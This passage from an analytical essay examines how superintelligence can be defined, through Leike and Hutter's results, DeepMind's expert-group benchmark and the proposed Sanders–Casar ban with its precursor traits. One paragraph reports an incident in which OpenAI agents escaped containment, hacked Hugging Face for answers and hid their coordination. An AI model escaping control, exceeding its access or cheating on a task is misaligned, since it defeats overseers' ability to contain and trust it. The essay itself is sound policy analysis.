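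*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed how serious this problem can be. Leike and Hutter start with a version of AIXI built for one reference machine and describe an environment in which its first action leads to no reward for ever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. Under a permissible weighting that gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight, that version of AIXI scores at most 0.01, and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Other permissible weightings bring an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

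These weightings are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that the reference machines behind them should count as unnatural. But nobody has a good account of what makes a reference machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to single out a natural machine by how easily the machines imitate one another, and found that this method yields no solution. Another option is to accept only machines with a short translation to some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

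Chilson and Schwitzgebel argued in February 2026 that any such attempt will fail, because there is no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight all possible goals and environments so that every system can be placed on one scale. People would fail in nearly all environments, including the deep sea and interstellar space, and they can't dodge softballs while hovering in the air. A list of tasks that people do well is therefore a very small and partial selection. Weighting by simplicity seemed to avoid this problem because it relies on mathematics rather than on what any culture or species values. But Leike and Hutter's result means that this weighting, the best-known neutral one, still depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. The result doesn't prove Chilson and Schwitzgebel right, since someone may yet find a natural reference machine.

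A defender of superintelligence can accept all this and reply that a superintelligence would be like agent C. C beats A and B in both environments, so it can't rank below either of them, whatever the weights.

However, Leike and Hutter also prove that this kind of dominance is impossible over all computable environments. If C does better than A in any environment, the two must at some point act differently after the same sequence of events. There is then another environment that reproduces those events, rewards any agent that does what A did, and gives every other agent nothing from then on. C does worse than A in that environment, so it doesn't dominate A.

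The reply therefore works only if the set of tasks is limited. Limiting it loses little, because nobody cares about an environment whose only notable feature is that it rewards A's habits. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the set could be limited to tasks of "current and future human interest". Someone would still have to draw up the list, and a software company and a group of nurses might draw up different ones, but they would no longer have to agree on how much each task counts.

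Because the definition refers to "virtually all" tasks, the weights can again change which system scores higher. If A scores 0.9 and C scores 0.1 in a third environment, C is still ahead in two of the three. With weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, C leads 0.331 to 0.325. If the third environment's weight rises to 1/4, A leads 0.438 to 0.344.

A definition could deal with this by limiting how important the exceptions may be. Suppose that testers mark every task from 0 to 1, and that the machine leads by at least 0.2 on most tasks but may trail by as much as 1 on the exceptions. If the exceptions carry a share $d$ of the total weight, the machine is certain to stay ahead overall when

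$$0.2(1-d) > d,$$

which means when $d$ is less than one-sixth. People with very different priorities would then all rank the machine higher, unless some of them thought that the exceptions made up a sixth or more of what matters. The wider the machine's lead elsewhere, the more exceptions it can afford. DeepMind's definition gives no figure for either.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the exceptions to last. They think people will probably keep outperforming AI at some things as long as its architecture differs from the brain's. They consider "hyperintelligence" much more likely than superintelligence. The term comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider and also covers systems that combine superhuman strengths with subhuman weaknesses. If they are right, superintelligence may be hard to reach, but that doesn't make it badly defined.

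### Ten years' work with the technology of 2010

Nobody can calculate the score, so in practice the definition depends on a comparison with people. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the size of a research field or a large corporation, spending ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such a group and would do the same tasks in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The group may organise itself however works best, including leaving the job to its best member, so a machine can't win just because the people voted on every move, as the World team did against Kasparov.

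The 2010 date stops the human standard from rising as tools and education improve. Without it, people could, in the extreme case, respond to any task by building a superintelligence to do the work, so no machine could surpass them. Genewein and colleagues think a group starting in 2010 could not build one within its ten years. They don't specify in the definition whether the group may improve its own tools during that time, but this remark suggests that it may.

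Because the comparison is fixed at 2010, the experts would have chess programs that could already beat every human, so at chess the machine would really be competing against a 2010 program. A machine could also far outperform the 2010 group and still do no better than a 2026 company with good AI tools, so the comparison is of little use for judging it against people today.

The date also doesn't stop people from changing their minds about what counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human level" a shifting standard because people once regarded chess as a peak of human intellect and stopped doing so when machines mastered it. To prevent this, a definition would need to fix the list of tasks as well as the year. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask why humans should be the standard at all, when apes presumably have general intelligence too. Humans are a good standard for DeepMind's purpose because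 people want to know when machines will surpass them.

Genewein and colleagues consider another definition that needs no date, which they call "human obsolescence". On this definition, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. They reject it partly because it might be much harder to meet, since people who use AI well might continue to add something to very powerful systems. They also think it invites the mistaken conclusion that people would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer contribute any thinking, they would still be needed to use the machine for purposes they find worthwhile.

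The second reason counts against the name more than against the test. An evaluator could run a version of this test now, without recreating the conditions of 2010, by giving the same job to a model alone and to the model with a team. The test would also deal with the problem of the chess player with a laptop, because it measures whether a person can add anything to the machine. But if the people and the machine worked together badly, the people might look useless when they weren't. The two definitions also measure different things. A pocket calculator has made human help useless for long multiplication, but that doesn't show how widely capable the calculator is.

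The definition allows the machine to be almost any size, so a single superintelligence may be a collective of millions of copies that interact with the world in parallel. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because both sides are then groups, but a developer might also reach superintelligence by buying more computers. Genewein and colleagues accept this. They think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems running much faster than people were a superintelligence, even if no single copy was cleverer than a person. They leave open which kinds of task such a collective would be better at.

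The definition sets no limit on cost either. Legg and Hutter defend leaving out such limits by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. That is convincing about the word "intelligent", but a system's effect on the world depends heavily on its cost. A machine that could beat the experts for a thousand dollars a problem would change far more than one that needed a billion. The difference might not last long, though. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall fourfold each year, which would bring a billion dollars down to just under a thousand in ten years.

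### How it answers the five questions

| Question | DeepMind's answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what has the intelligence? | An AI system, which may be millions of copies | Which tools it may use, at what cost, and with how much human guidance |
| Which tasks count, and how much? | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Who lists the tasks, and how important the exceptions may be |
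| What kind of scale? | The Legg–Hutter score in theory, victory over a human group in practice | How to rank two systems that win at different tasks |
| Which humans? | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Whether the group may improve its tools |
| How large a margin? | Reliable superiority, in about a tenth of the time | How much better the results must be |

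DeepMind's definition is a clear improvement on Bostrom's "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans". It is much more specific about whom the machine is compared with, and it states part of the required margin in terms of time, which testers can measure even though they can't measure general intelligence. Its treatment of tasks is the weakest part. Ten thousand experts have no advantage over one at comforting a frightened child, so it matters that the group may choose its best member for the task. But a machine can't sensibly comfort a child in a tenth of the time, so the speed requirement suits research and engineering much better than the other things people care about.

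### Could anyone run the comparison?

Genewein and colleagues admit that their definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks". If 20,000 experts each cost $100,000 a year (both figures are illustrative), ten years of their work on one task would cost $20 billion, and the definition calls for this on virtually all tasks. A bigger obstacle than money is that experts in 2026 can't forget what they have learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues also doubt that we would recognise a superintelligence if we had one, and are certain we wouldn't if we gave it only mundane tasks.

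The historical record can partly stand in for the experiment, because many experts had already spent years on some problems before AI tackled them. Thousands of programmers had worked on the core of the Linux operating system over more than thirty years when an AI system found nearly a thousand security flaws in it, confirmed them and drafted repairs. The AI appears to have outperformed a large group, but most of those programmers were building the system, not searching it for flaws. Ten thousand experts searching full-time for a decade might have found the same ones.

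The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude comes closer on a single task. But the mathematicians who had worked on the problem since 1859 were not a coordinated group and probably never numbered in the tens of thousands at once. Alpöge also guided Claude, so the AI did not find the proof alone.

The speed requirement is easier to check against work that people know how to do. Axiom's agents took 24 days to produce their computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups. In 2012, a team of fifteen led by Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked proof of one part of that classification, the odd order theorem, after six years, using technology close to that of 2010. The original proof of the theorem was 255 pages long, and the original proof of the whole classification covers some 15,000. If the work grows in proportion to the page count,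 the whole classification would take about 5,300 person-years, or about 97 days for 20,000 people. On this very crude estimate, the agents were four times as fast as such a group, short of the required ten. A group of that size would lose a lot of time to coordination, which might well raise the figure above ten. With 50,000 perfectly organised people, it would fall below two. For work that people can divide up easily, the phrase "tens of thousands" is therefore too vague to settle whether the agents meet the requirement.

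These cases are also a biased sample, because AI succeeded in all of them. The definition requires a system to outperform the group reliably, so an evaluator would have to choose the problems in advance and count the failures.

Some new tests have superintelligence in their names but measure something more modest. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 60 research projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to robotics. In August 2026 the best system scored 51.6 out of 100 when it had to choose its own method. The average over 18 systems was 50.9 with full instructions, 29.1 with only the name of a method and 26.6 with no method. Average scores therefore fell much more when agents had to turn a named method into a working procedure than when they also had to choose the method. Newer models have probably raised these scores. But people had already prepared a reference solution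 for every project, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system could outperform a large group of experts. The whole benchmark took about 31,000 hours to build, or some 16 person-years, while DeepMind's standard would need 200,000 person-years for a single task.

Demis Hassabis has suggested giving an AI only the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. This test would be easier to run because people have already done their side of the experiment. However, it covers only one task, and it compares the AI with one person rather than tens of thousands of experts.

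Genewein and colleagues propose tests that need few or no people, such as contests between AI systems or program-generated tasks of increasing complexity. Chess engines already compete this way, far above the level of any human player. Such tests could show that one machine is better than another even when people can no longer keep up. But a contest between machines can't show how the 2010 experts would have ranked unless some of the machines have also competed against people.

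## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the problem of a legal definition

Genewein and colleagues could accept an impractical test because its result carries no legal penalty. A law needs a definition that a court can apply to a particular system. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI in the United States and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

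### The wording of the ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defines superintelligence in two parts. The first covers a system that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

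The word "match" would have made AGI a kind of superintelligence, but the bill as introduced is narrower. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the first half of its definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It still sets no margin, so a system with a small lead would qualify.

The definition applies to a "system", which could mean a model alone, a model with its tools or a thousand copies working together. The summary's phrase about easy modification stops a developer from avoiding the ban by leaving out a web browser that any user could add in an afternoon. But what counts as easy depends on who is making the change, since a month of retraining is easy for a company with a data centre but impossible for most of its customers.

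Proposals for a ban usually concern AI that would surpass people in "nearly all domains", as the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* puts it. "Most" is a lower standard, and "domains or tasks" allows two ways of counting. Suppose someone divides mental work into ten domains, with 400 tasks each in mathematics and programming and 25 in each of the other eight. A machine that is ahead only in mathematics and programming leads in 800 of 1,000 tasks but in two of ten domains, so it is a superintelligence if either count is enough.

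"Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of a typical adult, the best specialist in each field or a large organisation. A prosecutor would prefer the typical adult as the standard, while a defendant would prefer the organisation. American courts tend to resolve serious ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

The Statement on Superintelligence is clearer about this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published it in October 2025. The Statement describes the goal of leading AI companies as a superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A draft bill on data centres from Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) quotes the Statement's demand for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and "strong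 public buy-in". This prohibition could therefore end, while the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill is permanent.

| Wording | Tasks | Which humans | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, first half | A broad range | Unspecified, so perhaps any typical person | None, since a match is enough |
| Introduced bill, first half | Most domains or tasks | Unspecified, so perhaps any typical person | Any lead |
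| Second half | Disempowering humanity | In effect, humans organised together | Enough to succeed |
| 2025 Statement | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans, most naturally taken singly | Significant |

The second half of the bill's definition doesn't mention human performance, but it implies a very demanding comparison with organised humans, because a system that could disempower humanity would have to defeat governments and armies. It doesn't require a broad range of abilities, so a machine that was good at little except designing deadly viruses might qualify. The summary also lowers the standard by including "undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity. A successful disinformation campaign might undermine a government and still leave humanity in charge of its affairs.

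### The precursor traits

The bill would also ban systems that fall short of superintelligence but show signs of leading to it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them.

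One trait is a system's ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: the ability to deceive people, to "modify its own functions", and to "uplift" the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

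Some of these capabilities are much easier to test than general intelligence. To measure uplift, an evaluator could give one group the AI and another only ordinary tools, then have experts judge both groups' plans for a harmless stand-in for a weapon. The bearer is then a person with the AI, and the comparison class is people without it. Deception is harder to define. Poker programs, which have beaten professional players for years, deceive humans in a sense when they bluff. "Modify its own functions" might mean rewriting the numbers inside a network, or only saving notes that change how a model behaves the next day.

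### Two systems under the bill

Suppose a court has to judge a leading model of late 2026 that can prove new theorems and find security flaws but learns little from practice at an unfamiliar game. The model knows more than a typical adult about most university subjects, so a prosecutor with a list of examinations could argue that it exceeds human performance in most domains. The defence could cite Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten abilities, in which GPT-5 reached the level of an educated adult on only two. Newer models are stronger, but the court would still have to choose which list of subjects or abilities to use. The prosecutor's case would be much weaker if the model were compared with the best specialist in each field.

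The precursor traits make most of this argument unnecessary. If the model can hack into computers despite restrictions, the ban applies no matter how bad its memory is. The pause would probably apply too, because Stan reports that it covers systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

Suppose someone runs 5,000 copies of a model. Each copy is worse than a typical adult at most tasks, but the copies share a record of their work and together outperform individual experts in most fields. Training the model took $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the number that triggers the pause, and running more copies adds no training, so a limit on training does not cover the network. The ban covers it if the whole network counts as one "system", but not if each copy is a separate system. Even the whole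 network might do worse than the tens of thousands of coordinated experts in DeepMind's definition, so it could be a superintelligence under the bill but not under that definition.

Sanders probably wants to cover such networks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their coordination. The bill could define a system as any set of models that operate together. That would work well when one company runs all the models, but if 5,000 businesses each owned one agent and the agents traded information, it would be hard to say who had developed the system. If people checked the agents' work, the definition would also need to specify whether a company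 that employs people can be an AI system.

### Whether the bill covers AI already in use

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing today. Its best evidence is a September press release in which the sponsors said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits. The magazine also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

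The objection about hacking is very hard to answer, because the trait is specific and current models have it. The objection about research depends on what "automate" means. If it means doing the whole process, no current system qualifies, since people still set the research priorities. If doing part of the process is enough, it also covers ordinary programs that have tuned the settings of AI models for years. The press release makes the narrower reading harder for the sponsors to defend, though it doesn't decide how a court would read the law.

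Roll Call reports that Casar responded that the bill would not pause all AI and expressed excitement about possible "medical breakthroughs". His response addresses the worry that the bill would ban even spam filters, but not the objection to banning the leading models. His hope for medical breakthroughs is also in tension with the trait about weapons, because a program that helps researchers design proteins for medicines might also help someone design a toxin.

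Supporters can make a stronger argument that the bill is meant to cover today's leading models, because a ban that waited until a superintelligence existed might come too late to enforce. The press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, gives the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". On this argument, the danger justifies outlawing some useful systems. This position is coherent, but it needs evidence that the listed traits lead to superintelligence, and a trait as common as the ability to deceive is a poor predictor.

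Some people who want more regulation also think the proposal goes too far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, responded to the early September version in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but he opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, though the American pause would start whether or not other countries agreed.

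### Doing without a theory of intelligence

A law can often control something without defining it well. Drink-driving laws set a blood alcohol limit instead of defining drunkenness. The limit is an imperfect measure of who can drive safely, but drivers and police can all know what it is.

A list of dangerous capabilities can work in a similar way. Nobody has to decide whether intelligence is one quantity to test whether a model can break into a computer. Since any one capability is enough, nobody has to weight them against one another, which is what makes an uneven profile so hard to rank. A list also depends less on what people call things. Roll Call reports that President Donald Trump says he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", and a change of name like that would not affect which systems meet a test on the list.

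The drawback is that the law no longer targets superintelligence. It covers a narrow hacking program that nobody would call superintelligent, and it may miss a system that is dangerous in a way nobody listed. Suppose a machine could manage every large company better than its directors, without deceiving anyone or altering itself. It might gain enormous power and show none of the five traits described above. Prosecutors could try to cover it with the general phrase "could lead to" superintelligence, but they would again have to argue about what superintelligence is.

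Congress could instead name a regulator and let it decide. Under the bill, companies would submit plans to the new department before development and get its final approval before public release. A board would advise the department on scientific and technical matters. The Food and Drug Administration already works somewhat like this. It judges each drug without a complete theory of health, and it can change its tests as knowledge improves.

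Relying on a regulator's judgment makes the law somewhat less predictable, and that judgment may change with the president who appoints the regulator's head. Unpredictability matters more when the law can send someone to prison than when it only governs a licence. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. A developer accused of recklessly building something that "could lead to" superintelligence could reasonably argue that this law is too vague. The department could reduce the problem by publishing tests and telling developers in advance whether a planned system passes.

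### A checklist for the definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) offers a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived. It scores definitions on five criteria and then examines who controls them. Aguilera Briones applied it to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on performance but failed under definitions based on levels of capability, human psychological tests and learning efficiency. Under an economic definition, the answer was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so others might get different results, but the exercise shows how the verdict on a claim can depend on the definition even when the evidence is the same.

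A phrase such as "better than the average human" omits three details that matter under the framework: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The bill's phrase "human cognitive performance" omits them too. Conditions can change the result of a comparison, as GPT-5's scores with and without tools showed, so a court would need to know what the system and the humans could each use and how long they had.

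The other part of the checklist concerns authority, and Aguilera Briones applies only this part to thresholds that control deployment or contracts. It covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result, and who may revise it. The bill does fairly well on authorship and interest, because its sponsors don't sell AI, though they may gain politically from a broad ban. It does less well on certification, because the department would approve systems but a jury would decide whether someone had committed a crime, and the two might disagree about the same model. The advisory board provides expertise, but that isn't the same as letting outsiders repeat the tests. The department could change its own rules, but only Congress could change the definition in the law.

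The checklist can reveal the gaps in a definition, but not how to fill them. Congress could fill most of them by choosing a list of tasks, a group of people and a time limit. It would only have to show that these choices were clear and served the law's purpose, not that they captured the true nature of intelligence.

Neither chamber had passed the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, by early December 2026. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, and suggested it might win Republican support. Reason points out that the current bill uses that term once and never defines it. A narrower bill would avoid defining superintelligence, but it would still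 have to specify what is improving itself. A ban on AI that improves itself with no human involvement would not cover the mix of people and models that companies use now, while a ban on any use of AI in AI research would cover a programmer who asks a chatbot to fix a typo.
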